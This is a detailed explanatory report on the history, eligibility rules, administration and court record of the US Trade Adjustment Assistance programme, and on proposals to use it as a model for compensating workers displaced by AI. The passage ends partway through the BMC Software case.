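# Lessons from Trade Adjustment Assistance for compensating workers displaced by AI

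## What was Trade Adjustment Assistance, and why is it cited as a model for AI job losses?

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) was a United States federal programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. It gave them a weekly income while they retrained, paid for the training, and in its later years topped up the wages of older workers who took lower-paid jobs. Congress created it in 1962 and let it lapse in 2022. The Department of Labor has approved no new groups of workers since 1 July of that year, but people approved earlier can still receive benefits.

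The programme is being discussed again because of artificial intelligence. If AI puts large numbers of people out of work, governments will have to decide whether to give them the same support as other unemployed people or set up a more generous scheme just for them. The United States chose the more generous option for workers who lost their jobs because of trade, and TAA is its longest trial of that approach.

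### The bargain of 1962

In January 1962 President John F. Kennedy asked Congress for authority to cut existing tariffs by half in negotiations with other countries, as Time reported in *Foreign Trade Bold New Instrument*. His message to Congress, which the House Ways and Means Committee printed in *Trade Expansion Act of 1962* (1962), promised gains to nearly everybody. Exporters and farmers would sell more to Europe, and consumers would get a wider choice of goods at competitive prices. The losses would fall on a few. Kennedy put the workers whom a sharp rise in imports might hurt at under half of 1 percent of the total, and added that several hundred times as many owed their jobs to exports. (Both figures can hold only if the group was a good deal smaller than half a percent.)

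In 1939 the economist Nicholas Kaldor pointed out that a government can tax the people who gain from a policy to compensate those who lose. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), a history published by the Washington research centre Equitable Growth, starts from this argument. Suppose a tariff cut is worth $100 million a year to consumers and exporters and costs the workers in one industry $30 million. If the government taxes the winners $30 million and gives the money to those workers, the workers are no worse off and the winners still gain $70 million. Without the transfer, the country is still richer overall, but those workers are poorer.

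In 1954, David McDonald, president of the United Steelworkers, proposed a plan for helping trade-displaced workers to a presidential commission, which voted it down 16 to 1. Kennedy, then a first-term senator, introduced a similar plan as a bill and later made it part of his presidential campaign, which helped him win organised labour's endorsement. As president, he argued that people injured by foreign competition "should not be required to bear the full brunt of the impact". The Senate Finance Committee's report on the bill that became law, *Trade Expansion Act of 1962* (1962), lists trade agreements and adjustment assistance together as the means of achieving the act's goals. Unions backed the package, accepting lower tariffs in return for help for displaced workers.

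Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine said in remarks printed in the Congressional Record that the federal government was, for the first time, ready to take responsibility for direct assistance where economic injury was "traceable to national trade policy". The need to trace injuries to trade policy later caused much of the programme's trouble.

Under the rules of the first version of Trade Adjustment Assistance, workers could receive up to 75 percent of their old wage for a year, counting unemployment insurance, if they could show that imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause of their layoff. They could receive allowances for another 26 weeks while in free training, and could also claim relocation payments. Firms could get loans, tax breaks and technical advice.

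### What the programme paid for

The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers and the TAA Reauthorization Act of 2015* (2021) describes the benefits in their mature form, under a 2015 law. A group of workers from one firm, or a union, employer or state agency acting for them, first petitioned the Department of Labor, which investigated whether trade had "contributed importantly" to the job losses. Once the Department had certified the group, each member then applied separately for benefits at a local employment office.

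The income support, called the Trade Readjustment Allowance (TRA), began when a worker's ordinary unemployment insurance ran out, and continued at the same weekly rate. Its value therefore depended heavily on the state. In July 2019 the maximum unemployment benefit for a worker without dependants was $795 a week in Massachusetts and $240 in Arizona. The usual figure of 130 weeks is the combined length of the insurance and the allowance, and it built up in stages:

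- Unemployment insurance and basic TRA together covered 52 weeks. A worker who had drawn 20 weeks of insurance could draw 32 weeks of basic TRA.
- Workers in approved training could draw another 65 weeks, which brought the total to 117.
- A last 13 weeks went only to workers who needed them to finish a course leading to a degree or a recognised credential.

In a state that paid 26 weeks of unemployment insurance, TAA could add up to 104 more. Nearly all of that support depended on training. Workers had to enrol within 26 weeks of the layoff or certification, whichever came later. Those with a waiver, for ill health for example, could draw only the basic stage.

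The federal government did not cap the cost of a worker's training, though some states did. Before approving training, officials had to find that no suitable job was available and that the worker could reasonably expect to find work afterward. A suitable job was one of equal or higher skill that paid at least 80 percent of the old wage. About four in five trainees learned a specific occupation, usually in a classroom. Those who completed training in fiscal year 2019 had been enrolled for an average of 459 days, at an average cost of $15,087.

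The other benefits were smaller. States could refund 90 percent of the cost of looking for work beyond commuting distance, or of moving there for a job, up to $1,250 for each. A tax credit covered 72.5 percent of health insurance premiums. Workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paying job could choose wage insurance, which paid half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years.

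Few participants used every benefit. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022), 95 percent of participants in the 2021 fiscal year received employment services and case management, 51 percent received training, 11 percent received wage insurance, and fewer than 1 percent received an allowance for job search or relocation. This was partly because the law barred anyone from receiving TRA and wage insurance at the same time, but mostly because of the workers' own choices, since someone who wanted a job right away had little use for a fifteen-month course.

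### What other jobless workers get

Unemployment insurance (UI) is the joint federal and state system that pays most laid-off employees part of their former wage for a limited time, whatever caused the layoff. Many states pay it for up to 26 weeks and some for less, and a federal scheme adds weeks when a state's unemployment is high. According to the Council of Economic Advisers (2024), the president's in-house economists, UI is meant to keep people financially stable while they look for work, so that they stay in the labour force and have time to find a better job. Retraining takes longer than the job search UI is meant to support. At 459 days, or about 66 weeks, the average TAA course would outlast a 26-week benefit by about 40 weeks, even if the worker started the course on the first day of the benefit.

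Dislocated-worker services offer career advice, job-search help and subsidised training to people whose old jobs are not coming back, whatever the reason. Congress funds them under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014, and workers reach them through about 2,500 American Job Centers, the same offices that handled TAA. TAA differed mostly in offering more money and more certainty of receiving it. TAA's cash benefit, TRA, was an individual entitlement with no annual cap on total spending, so a worker who met the conditions got paid however many others had applied. The Congressional Research Service described TAA as "a more robust set of benefits and services" than people who lost their jobs for other reasons could expect.

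The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff or plant closing. A notice doesn't entitle workers to any benefits, but Andrew Dunn, a Harvard law student writing for the labour-law site OnLabor, says workers learn about unemployment insurance and training and have longer to look for a job.

### Why compensate one cause of job loss more than others?

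Most displaced workers eventually find another job, but the harm lasts longer than the unemployment. The Council of Economic Advisers, citing research by Steven Davis and Till von Wachter, describes the harm as sizable even in a strong labour market and considerably larger in a weak one. This is partly because some of what a worker knows, which economists call firm-specific human capital, is useful only at one firm. Twenty years of experience with one insurer's claims system, for example, can raise a person's pay there but count for very little at the next employer. Displaced workers may also lose their health cover, which more than 60 percent of Americans under 65 get through an employer, according to *Proactively Developing & Assisting the Workforce in the Age of AI* (Lee, Soroushian and colleagues, 2025). Long spells without work also harm people's health, and when many people in one town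 lose their jobs together, the losses spread to local businesses.

The hardship of losing a job doesn't depend on why the job was lost, which is a problem for any scheme like TAA. A machinist who loses a job to imports may face the same bills as a neighbour who loses one to a merger, so the case for paying the machinist more has to rest on something other than need.

Muskie's remark suggests one possible justification, which is responsibility. The government lowered tariffs for the general good, so it owes something to the people who were harmed as a result. This argument is weaker for AI, because companies decide to adopt the technology and there is no act of Congress comparable to the tariff cut. But it still has some force. Lee and colleagues observe that the tax system already favours investment in new capital, including AI systems, over support for existing workers. A government that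 promotes AI for growth is also in a similar position to Kennedy's.

The kind of loss may also matter. According to Equitable Growth, adjustment programmes usually address losses that are large for each person, concentrated in a group that officials can identify, and persistent. After a cyclical layoff, by contrast, much of the work returns when the economy recovers. Trade-related layoffs seem to have hurt people and places more than other layoffs because they struck whole communities at once. AI may not follow that pattern. The Council of Economic Advisers mapped AI exposure, which measures how well an occupation's tasks suit AI, not how many jobs are lost. It found the exposed jobs scattered across industries and most common in dense urban areas.

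Then there is politics. Workers who expect compensation have less reason to fight the change, and the 1962 bargain relied on that.

People have objected to singling out one cause of job loss for almost as long as TAA has existed. In 1973 President Richard Nixon proposed phasing out the programme and paying better unemployment benefits to everyone. Equitable Growth takes a similar view on AI. It argues that a general-purpose technology could displace people in almost any line of work, and that it would be perverse to give a well-paid professional displaced by AI far more than a low-wage worker who lost a job for an unrelated reason. Its preferred design improves basic support for all displaced workers and adds targeted help on top. This is hard to fault as a matter of fairness between workers, but it means paying many more people. It also gives up some of what attracted unions to the 1962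 deal, which was a visible promise to the particular workers whom the change would hurt.

### Who has proposed TAA as a model for AI

The idea of extending TAA to cover technology predates the current proposals. Dunn notes that Senator Gary Peters wanted to extend it to automation while the programme was still open. In March 2024 the White House's Council of Economic Advisers suggested that policymakers could build on TAA's lessons to revive the programme and expand it to cover workers displaced by AI. The Council warned about training, because skills learned under TAA may lose value over time and AI changes quickly. It also noted that the government can do little for workers displaced by AI if it cannot identify them.

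A year later Manning (2025), a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, recommended exploring an "automation adjustment assistance" programme that could scale with AI's effects on the labour market. That September, Lee and colleagues, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and the University of Notre Dame, made a more detailed proposal for income support, health benefits, training subsidies and relocation help, modelled on TAA. The mix would depend on the job market. They argued that the programme should mainly replace lost wages if AI left too few jobs, but that income support alone could keep people out of work and training when there were plenty of vacancies.

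Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed TAA for AI displacement among nine ideas in *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (October 2025). It grouped the idea with responses to a moderate scenario, in which AI brings measurable wage declines and job losses for large parts of the workforce. The economist Ioana Marinescu calls her version "AI insurance". Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning would start with roughly TAA's old budget and let it rise or fall with displacement. Anthropic said the ideas were not necessarily its own positions, but its later framework (Anthropic, 2026) kept much of the content. The framework recommended wage insurance even at about 5 percent unemployment. For unemployment near 10 percent, it suggested help for hard-hit industries that could include nearly the same benefits as TAA: longer income support, subsidised retraining, job-search allowances and relocation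 assistance.

Interest in Congress is bipartisan but has gone less far. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, a Senate bill of December 2025, is sponsored by Republicans Jim Banks and Jon Husted and Democrats Maggie Hassan and John Hickenlooper, as MacKenzie reported in *ARI Endorses Sen. Banks' AI and Jobs Bill*. The bill would create no benefit, but it includes a study of how to design better rapid retraining for workers displaced by AI, according to the Office of Senator Hickenlooper. PolicyRisk's summary, *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, calls the program under study the Rapid AI Adjustment Assistance Program, a name that resembles Trade Adjustment Assistance. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counted six bills on the subject in the year to mid-March 2026, which mainly prioritized better data and training.

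Senator Mark Warner's draft U.S. Senate bill, the *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026), would determine eligibility differently from TAA. It would use labour-market indicators, so individual workers would not have to prove that AI was the "sole or primary cause" of their job loss. TAA in its mature form did not require such strict proof either. It assessed groups of workers, and trade only had to be an important cause of their job losses.

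Equitable Growth complains that people who cite TAA as a model often give little thought to which parts of it worked. Four tests help to identify those parts. A programme can pass one test and fail another. For example, even excellent training doesn't help workers who never get into the programme.

- Attribution: could officials decide quickly and consistently which job losses trade had caused, and could they do the same for AI?
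- Reach: how many of the workers whom trade displaced received any help?
- Results: did the people who received help earn more, or find work sooner, than they would have done without it?
- Political survival: could the programme hold on to its funding and its supporters for as long as workers needed it?

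## How did the government decide that trade had cost workers their jobs?

The Department of Labor made one decision for a whole group of workers, usually everyone at a plant or firm. Its investigators compared the employer's records with import figures and with its customers' purchases. The details below come mainly from the programme's last full version, which Congress passed in 2015 and the department set out in regulations in 2020.

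### One petition, step by step

Two workers from the same firm could start a case by filing a petition. Their union, their employer or state employment officials could also file for them. Before 2002 the law listed only workers and their representatives, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 19—Customs Duties*, and until 2020 the Department of Labor required three workers' signatures. The federal government, not the employer, paid for the benefits, but some employers still would not help. One commenter on the Department's 2020 rule said that workers often filed because their firm had refused to.

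The petition form was two pages long, according the Congressional Research Service. Petitioners named the firm and the site, described what it made or did, and said how many people were losing their jobs and when. They also named someone at the firm who could answer questions about the business. They had to give a reason for believing that foreign trade had caused the layoffs, but they did not have to prove it. A worker might write that a big retailer had switched to a supplier in Vietnam, and an investigator would then find out whether that was true.

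One copy of the form went to the Department and another to the state governor. State officials had to offer the workers ordinary job-search help straight away, whatever the Department later decided. The Department checked within two working days that the form was complete, then announced the investigation in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Anyone with a substantial interest in the case then had ten days to ask for a public hearing.

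Most of the evidence came from questionnaires. The law, as reproduced in the Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, required officials to get the information they needed from the firm or one of its customers. Investigators could ask the firm about its employment, sales, output and imports, and about any work it had moved abroad, and could ask customers whether they had been buying more from foreign suppliers. Whoever filled in a questionnaire had to certify the answers. Investigators could also question the union, search public records and, if other methods failed, visit the site.

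A firm or customer that didn't answer within 20 days faced a subpoena, unless it could show that it would provide the information. In return, the Department kept confidential business information secret, so a retailer could disclose what it paid for imports without its competitors finding out.

The investigator had to finish all this within 40 days of the petition's filing. If a firm didn't cooperate, 20 days could pass before it was subpoenaed, and it normally had another seven to comply. The investigator then had at most 13 days to analyse the answers and reach a decision.

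A certifying officer then approved or denied the petition, and the Department published a summary with its reasons. One set of notices in the Federal Register lists denials for workers at Mercer (US) in Chicago and GlobalTex in Hudson, Massachusetts. The rules that applied to them covered only workers whose firms produced an "article", meaning a good as opposed to a service, and these firms did not. Workers whose petition was denied could ask the Department to reconsider or go to the Court of International Trade.

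Certification covered far more workers than those who had signed the petition. The Department of Labor's *Search Trade Adjustment Assistance Petitions*, a public database with more than 86,000 entries, includes a petition that workers at Bonney Forge in Allentown, Pennsylvania, filed on 9 March 1992. The Department certified the group on 11 June, covering trade-related layoffs from 1 July 1991 to 11 June 1994. A worker laid off in 1993 could therefore use the petition that colleagues had filed the year before. Under the 2020 rules, a certified group also included remote staff and agency workers whom the firm controlled, even if the certification didn't mention them.

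The Department did not collect the workers' names. State officials got a list from the employer, with a subpoena if necessary, and each worker then applied at a local job centre. To draw the weekly Trade Readjustment Allowance, a worker had to meet several conditions:

- The layoff fell within the dates that the certification covered.
- The worker had spent at least 26 of the previous 52 weeks employed at the firm.
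- The worker was entitled to state unemployment insurance and had not been disqualified from extended benefits.
- The worker was in approved training or had a waiver.

State officials could check most of this against wage and benefit records. They did not reconsider whether trade had caused the layoffs, and nobody had to explain why the firm had laid off one person and kept another.

### The conditions for certification

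Most of the law's complexity was in the group decision. A group that blamed imports had to meet four conditions, and all of them had to hold:

1. A significant number or proportion of the workers had lost their jobs or much of their working time, or were about to.
2. The firm's sales or production had fallen.
3. Imports of competing goods or services had risen.
4. The rise in imports had "contributed importantly" both to the job losses and to the fall in sales or production.

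Investigators generally compared conditions on the date of the petition with those a year earlier. The "firm" could be a subdivision of a company, which an older regulation, the Department of Labor's *29 CFR 90.2* (2016), defined as one establishment in a larger firm or a distinct section of an establishment. Workers at a failing plant could therefore qualify even if its owner was doing well elsewhere.

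The first three conditions were fairly simple comparisons of numbers, but the fourth required judgment. Investigators had to consider what percentage of the fall in sales was due to imports and look for anything that weakened or broke the link, such as the loss of a contract for some unrelated reason. The regulations set no minimum percentage and allowed a "quantitative or qualitative" analysis, so two careful officials could disagree about whether a cause was important, given the same figures.

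The fourth condition excluded cases where a firm was shrinking for reasons other than imports, such as poor products, even though imports in its industry were growing. Falling sales and rising imports were therefore not enough to qualify.

Different conditions applied when an employer had moved the work abroad or begun buying the same goods or services from a foreign supplier. The group still had to show significant job losses, and the change had to have contributed importantly to them. But sales did not have to fall, which makes sense because a company that moves its factory to a cheaper country may well sell more than before.

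### Suppliers, finishing firms and injury findings

Job losses from trade can spread to firms that do not compete with imports. If a car plant closes because of imported cars, the firm that made its seats may close too, even if nobody is importing seats. Later versions of the law therefore let some groups of workers rely on a certification that workers at another firm had already won.

Workers at a firm that supplied parts or services to a certified firm did not have to prove that the lost business had caused their layoffs if the parts made up at least 20 percent of the supplier's production or sales. Below 20 percent, they had to show that the lost business had contributed importantly to the layoffs. Workers at downstream producers, which did work such as final assembly, packaging or transport for the certified firm, always had to show this. For both suppliers and downstream producers, the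 work had to relate to the product or service that the first certification was based on.

The 20 percent rule replaced a difficult question about cause with a fairly easy one about sales, so it would certify some workers who had lost their jobs for reasons other than trade. For example, if a supplier with 25 percent of its sales going to a certified plant closed because of a fire, its workers would still qualify under the test as written.

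Another shortcut used the findings of the International Trade Commission (ITC), a federal agency that investigates whether American industries have been injured by a surge in imports or by foreign goods that are subsidised or sold at unfairly low prices. If the ITC found injury and publicly named a firm as part of the injured industry, workers who had lost their jobs there could qualify without a separate investigation of the cause. They had to petition within a year after the finding was published, and their layoffs had to fall within that year or the year before it.

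This was the closest TAA came to a presumption of eligibility, under which workers qualify by meeting a simple condition. One agency had already studied the whole industry, so the Department of Labor didn't need to repeat the work for each plant. But an industry-wide finding is weak evidence about a particular firm. A badly run furniture maker might have failed anyway, but its workers would still qualify.

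### From "major cause" to "contributed importantly"

The first version of the programme, from 1962, demanded much stronger proof. The Senate Finance Committee described it as help for workers who were seriously injured, or might be injured, by increased imports "resulting from concessions granted in trade agreements". A concession was a tariff cut or similar promise the United States had made to another country. According to Hornbeck (2013), in a history for Congress titled *Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) and Its Role in U.S. Trade Policy*, petitioners had to show that imports were rising, that a tariff reduction was the major cause of the rise, and that the rise was the major cause of their injury. "Major" meant more important than all other causes combined.

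So there were two causal links, and each had to pass the halfway mark:

tariff cut → more imports → job losses

Workers could meet the combined requirement even if a tariff cut accounted for only about 26 percent of the job losses. This would happen if the cut caused 51 percent of the growth in imports and that growth caused 51 percent of the job losses (0.51 × 0.51). But imports usually grow for many reasons, including lower wages abroad, better foreign products and changes in exchange rates. It is hard to show that a tariff cut of a few percentage points, possibly years earlier, mattered more than all of those together.

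The Tariff Commission, which later became the U.S. International Trade Commission (ITC), decided the cases. An early annual report in its archive lists investigations for zinc workers, transistor radio workers, iron ore miners and workers at a cotton sheeting mill. Hornbeck counts 6 petitions from workers and 12 from whole industries between 1963 and 1969, none of which led to assistance. The process also took months and was expensive for applicants.

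In 1969 the Commission began to read the same law more generously and approved its first petitions. But only about 54,000 workers had won certification by 1975, according to *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (1987), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

Under the Trade Act of 1974, workers no longer had to connect the imports to a tariff cut. The Act also weakened the required link between imports and job losses, so that imports only had to have "contributed importantly" to the losses. The law defines this as a cause that is "important but not necessarily more important than any other cause". Congress also moved the decisions to the Department of Labor and gave it 60 days for each case, later cut to 40.

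Certifications then rose enormously, to more than 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. The new test doesn't explain all of the increase, because half of those certifications came in 1980 alone, when car imports were rising quickly and the American car industry was laying off workers on a huge scale. But the old test had kept out nearly everybody for years, and it is hard to see how so many car workers could have passed it. The change also made the test vague. GAO's *Certifying Workers for Adjustment Assistance* (1977), an audit of the first year, criticised unspecific criteria and inconsistent readings of the law.

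The 1974 change also weakened the original justification for the programme. President Kennedy had spoken of an obligation to help "those who suffer as a result of national trade policy", as quoted by the Office of Technology Assessment. After 1974 workers could qualify if they lost their jobs because a foreign company had designed a better chair, even if the United States had not changed its tariff on chairs. Officials no longer had to trace the injury to a government decision, which gave them a test they could apply in practice.

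### A furniture plant under both laws

An invented example shows how much difference the standard made. Suppose a North Carolina plant makes wooden bedroom furniture and employs 400 people. Over a year, its sales fall from $80 million to $60 million, and it lays off 120 workers. The plant imports nothing itself, but customs statistics show that national imports of wooden bedroom furniture rise 30 percent in the same year.

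Those figures suggest that imports were involved, but they don't show that this plant lost business to them. To find out whether it did, an investigator asks the plant's three biggest customers, all retail chains, where they bought their bedroom furniture in each year.

| Where the three chains bought | Year before | Latest year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The North Carolina plant | $50 million | $34 million | −$16 million |
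| Other American makers | $30 million | $31 million | +$1 million |
| Foreign makers | $20 million | $29 million | +$9 million |
| Total | $100 million | $94 million | −$6 million |

The chains cut their purchases from the plant by $16 million. They spent $9 million more on imports and $1 million more with other American makers, and they bought $6 million less furniture overall, perhaps because fewer people were moving. The plant lost another $4 million in sales to small shops, which the investigator didn't survey. If all the extra imports replaced the plant's furniture, imports account for $9 million of its $20 million loss, or 45 percent.

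Under the 1974 standard, this group should qualify. Many workers have lost their jobs, sales have fallen, and competing imports have risen. Imports explain 45 percent of the lost sales, which surely makes them an important cause, even though other causes explain the remaining 55 percent.

Under the 1962 standard, the same group loses on the second link because 45 percent is less than half. But the share would pass 50 percent if the small shops had shifted just over $1 million of their purchases to imports. The decision would therefore depend on shops that nobody had surveyed, and both sides would have good reason to argue about them. Under the 1974 standard, those shops are almost irrelevant.

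Even with that evidence, the workers would still have to prove the first link. Suppose an economist estimates that a recent tariff cut caused a third of the growth in imports, with the rest due to lower costs and better designs abroad. The petition would then fail no matter how many shops the investigator surveys, because the tariff cut was not the major cause. This part of the test is much harder to check. An investigator can look up how much a retailer imported in its invoices, but has to estimate how much it would have imported if the tariff had stayed the same.

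The workers would lose under the 1974 law too if the facts were slightly different. If the chains had switched to a furniture maker in Virginia, the investigator would find that the customers' imports had not risen and would probably deny the petition. If the plant had instead bought computer-controlled saws and needed fewer people to make the same amount of furniture, its sales and production would hold steady. The petition would then fail on the second condition, even if the owner openly said that the saws had replaced the workers.

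### Work moved abroad, parts and services

The 1974 test also missed some people who had clearly lost their jobs because of trade. If the owner of the furniture plant moved production to Mexico and sold the furniture in Canada, imports into the United States would not rise, and the workers would fail the third condition. They could also fail if they were laid off well before the first furniture arrived from Mexico.

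Congress dealt with part of this problem in 1993, when it approved the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) and created a separate programme for people who lost their jobs because of trade with Mexico and Canada, including workers whose employers had moved production there. In 2002 it merged that programme into TAA. But a move abroad still generally qualified workers for help only if their jobs went to a country that had a trade agreement with the United States. A furniture worker whose job went to Mexico could qualify because of the move, while one whose job went to Vietnam generally had to show a rise in imports. The 2009 expansion dropped this restriction.

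Parts makers also had a long-standing complaint. O'Hara (1983), in *Worker Adjustment Assistance*, called the programme "underinclusive" because it left out component and service workers who were clearly victims of trade. A firm that made drawer handles for the North Carolina plant could lose a quarter of its business when the plant cut production, but its workers did not qualify unless imports of drawer handles had risen. The 2002 law allowed them to qualify through the supplier rule. A later version of the law also let parts makers cite imports of the finished product, so a handle maker could cite the rise in imported bedroom furniture.

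Before 2009, a call-centre worker whose job moved to the Philippines usually could not qualify for Trade Adjustment Assistance, because the program required the worker's employer to produce an article, and a call centre does not. A 2009 law extended coverage to service workers and, for a short time, to public-sector workers.

That wider coverage kept expiring. It lapsed in February 2011, and Congress restored it for private-sector service workers that October. It lapsed again in January 2014 and returned in June 2015, when Congress also ordered the Department to reconsider petitions it had denied in the gap. The Congressional Research Service reports that the narrower rules came back on 1 July 2021 for the programme's last year. Service workers who filed new petitions were no longer eligible, and a company's move abroad again counted mainly when the jobs went to a country that had a free-trade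 agreement with the United States. Call-centre workers who petitioned in June 2021 could therefore be certified, while others who lost their jobs for the same reason but petitioned in July could not.

### Evidence from outside the firm

Employers supplied many of the facts in a TAA case, but investigators could check some of the most important ones elsewhere. In the furniture example, the plant's books show its sales and the number of people it laid off, and customs statistics show the national rise in imports. The crucial $9 million figure comes from the retail chains, which know what they bought and from whom. If the plant's managers blamed imports for losing a contract that had really gone to a firm in Virginia, investigators could find that out from the customers.

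Laid-off workers could hardly have collected this evidence themselves, since they had no right to see a retailer's purchase records and the retailer had no reason to share them. The Department could demand the records and promise to keep them confidential, which is a large part of why a two-page form was enough to start a case.

Customer surveys worked well for a plant that sold most of its output to three chains. For a manufacturer that sold directly to thousands of households, the investigator would have had no large buyers to survey and would have had to rely on national import figures, which show what happened to the market as a whole but not to a particular firm.

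Cases about work moving abroad depended more on the employer, because investigators mainly had to establish what the firm itself had done. The regulations directed them to questionnaires, public records and other reliable sources. If the move had not happened yet, the firm had to have gone beyond announcing it and taken a concrete step, such as securing a building in the other country, shipping equipment there or hiring staff.

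## How consistent were the decisions, and how often were they disputed?

According to Hornbeck, economists warned early on that any measure of the harm from trade would be inexact, if not arbitrary. The Department of Labor's decisions in the early 1980s seemed to confirm this. Equitable Growth reports that the approval rate rose from 65 percent in the late 1970s to 81 percent in 1980, then fell below 15 percent in 1981 and 1982.

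The fall was probably less steep than those figures suggest. GAO's *Information on the 1974 Trade Act Worker Adjustment Assistance Program Certification Process* (1982), a review by Congress's audit agency, reports that the Department approved 38 percent of petitions in 1980, 16 percent in 1981 and about 19 percent in the first half of 1982. The 81 percent is most likely a share of workers, not petitions. In 1980 the Department approved petitions from enormous car plants and denied many from small firms, so it could accept most of the workers while turning down most of the petitions. It certified about 685,000 workers that fiscal year. If they were 81 percent of the total, the average approved petition covered roughly 560 people and the average denied one about 80. Even so, the approval rate for petitions fell by more than half between 1980 and 1981.

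### Why approvals fell in 1981

The law explains very little of this. In 1981 Congress voted for a stricter test, which required imports to be at least as important as any other cause. But GAO reported in September 1982 that the Department had not yet applied it, and by 2002 the statute's wording was again "contributed importantly".

The applicants had changed a good deal. News that car workers had won benefits in 1980 prompted petitions from car parts workers, but the law then did not let them rely on imports of finished cars. Many car dealership workers also applied, and the Department decided to refuse those whose dealerships were independently owned. Officials would probably have denied most of these petitions in any year.

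Officials had also become stricter. GAO found no formal policy of denying more petitions, but it said the atmosphere had changed. The new Reagan administration wanted to cut spending, TAA had cost about $1.2 billion more than its budget for 1980, and in June 1981 responsibility for certification moved to a different part of the Department. Eight of the 12 investigators GAO interviewed said the Department was now denying borderline cases that it would have approved before 1981. Their division chief agreed that the Department now tended to deny such cases rather than approve them.

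GAO could not measure how much stricter officials and weaker applications each contributed to the fall in approvals, but its sample allows a rough guess. It examined 30 of the 295 petitions that the Department denied in September and October 1981, and the staff who had handled them considered four, or 13 percent, to be borderline. If the same share of denials was borderline all year, approving those cases would have raised the 1981 approval rate from 16 percent to about 27 percent, reversing half of the drop from 38 percent. Thirty cases from two months are too few for a more precise estimate, but they suggest that both causes mattered a lot.

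Because the standard was vague, officials could easily become stricter without a change in the law. The Department's manual for investigators said it was not practical to define a procedure for deciding whether imports had "contributed importantly". If a survey of a firm's customers was inconclusive, an investigator could look at national import figures instead. Decisions were also inconsistent after the early 1980s. Equitable Growth reports that the economist Benjamin Hyman studied 20 years of data and found that some investigators were much more likely than others to approve petitions from the same industry. He used this difference to study the effects of retraining.

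### Delays and errors

Customer surveys were supposed to establish what had caused the job losses, and 18 of the 30 cases in GAO's sample included one. The surveys took five months on average, although the law gave the Department only 60 days for the whole decision. In six cases the surveyed customers accounted for less than 30 percent of the firm's sales, and in one of those for only 2.8 percent. Investigators often had no way to verify the answers. They believed visiting the firm produced better information, but a tight travel budget and a backlog of cases had made visits less common.

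The Office of Technology Assessment found that waits of five or six months for certification were common in the late 1970s. But the average worker waited 14 to 16 months between the layoff and the first payment, so certification accounted for only about a third of the delay. Workers and unions typically filed seven months after the layoff, often because nobody had told them about the programme. After certification, another two or three months could pass before workers claimed, often because state agencies had not notified them. When the first payment arrived, 50 to 70 percent of recipients were working again.

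The Department later became much faster. GAO's *Dislocated Workers* (1994) reported that the Department made 94 percent of its decisions under the new NAFTA programme in 40 days or less. In 2007 GAO found that the Department generally processed TAA petitions on time and had certified two-thirds of those it investigated. Dropping the causal test might not have got help to workers quickly. GAO testified in September 1992 that certification and notification caused most of the delay in TAA training, but that a sister programme with no certification was also slow.

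Quick decisions were not always carefully investigated. GAO's *Dislocated Workers* (1992), an audit for Senator Al Gore, examined complaints that the process unfairly denied workers help. It found flaws in the investigations of 63 percent of all petitions and 65 percent of denied ones, as quoted in Judge Delissa Ridgway's 2006 opinion in *Former Employees of BMC Software, Inc. v. United States Secretary of Labor*. Flaws must therefore have been about as common in approvals as in denials. One major flaw was that the Department relied on incomplete or unsupported information from employers. In one case, it denied a petition after accepting what it heard about a parent company's imports. It reversed itself after union officials intervened and it learned that the company was importing goods from its own foreign operation. GAO's percentages don't measure how many decisions were wrong, because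 a flawed investigation can still lead to the right decision.

### Reconsideration and the trade court

According to the Congressional Research Service, workers had 30 days after a denial appeared in the Federal Register to ask the Department to reconsider. They could also sue in the Court of International Trade, a federal court, within 60 days of either the original denial or a refusal to change it. The judges asked whether substantial evidence supported the denial. They could uphold it or send the case back for more investigation (a remand). The government disputed whether they could also order the Department to certify a group.

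Few workers challenged denials in court. GAO sampled 92 denied petitions for its 1992 audit. Workers asked for reconsideration in 19 of those cases and sued in three. Litigation was still rare a decade later. Ridgway cites a count of 74 court appeals between January 2001 and October 2004, fewer than 20 a year, while the Department was denying hundreds of petitions annually.

Those who did sue nearly always won. Ridgway looked at cases filed from 2002 to 2005 and found 45 that had reached a result on the merits. The Department eventually certified the workers in 41 of them. The court upheld the other four denials, but only after at least one remand had given the Department time to collect more evidence. In most cases the government's lawyers did not defend the original decision and instead asked for a "voluntary remand", in which the Department takes the case back and investigates again.

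Ridgway concluded that the Department was probably depriving thousands of workers of benefits they were owed. Ridgway reasoned that few petitioners had lawyers to tell them whether they had a good case, so the denials nobody appealed were likely to be just as faulty as those that reached the court. That conclusion seems too strong for the programme as a whole. People willing to spend a year or more on a lawsuit probably have better evidence than those who give up, and around ten of the recent cases depended on a single policy about software and similar goods. Still, the 41-to-4 record means that a denial was poor evidence that trade had not caused the layoffs.

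### BMC Software

BMC Software, a large Houston company, announced in July 2003 that it would cut about 900 jobs. The Houston Chronicle reported that BMC would offset some of the cuts by adding positions in India and Israel. Four people who lost their jobs that August petitioned for TAA in late December. They attached the article and about 25 pages of BMC job advertisements, most for work in those two countries.

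The Department asked a human resources manager at BMC five questions, including whether the workers produced "an article of any kind", the legal question the Department itself had to decide. The manager replied with marketing copy about "software solutions". On 20 January 2004, less than a month after the workers filed, the Department denied the petition because the firm did not produce an article. A notice that the investigation had begun appeared in the Federal Register three weeks after the denial, in effect inviting the workers to request a hearing when the petition had already been decided.

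When the workers asked for reconsideration, they pointed out that BMC's website had an online shop for its "products". An official called the same manager, who said that BMC did not mass-produce software or put it on disks, and that it had not moved any jobs abroad. The official wrote a five-sentence memo about the call, and the Department denied the petition again.

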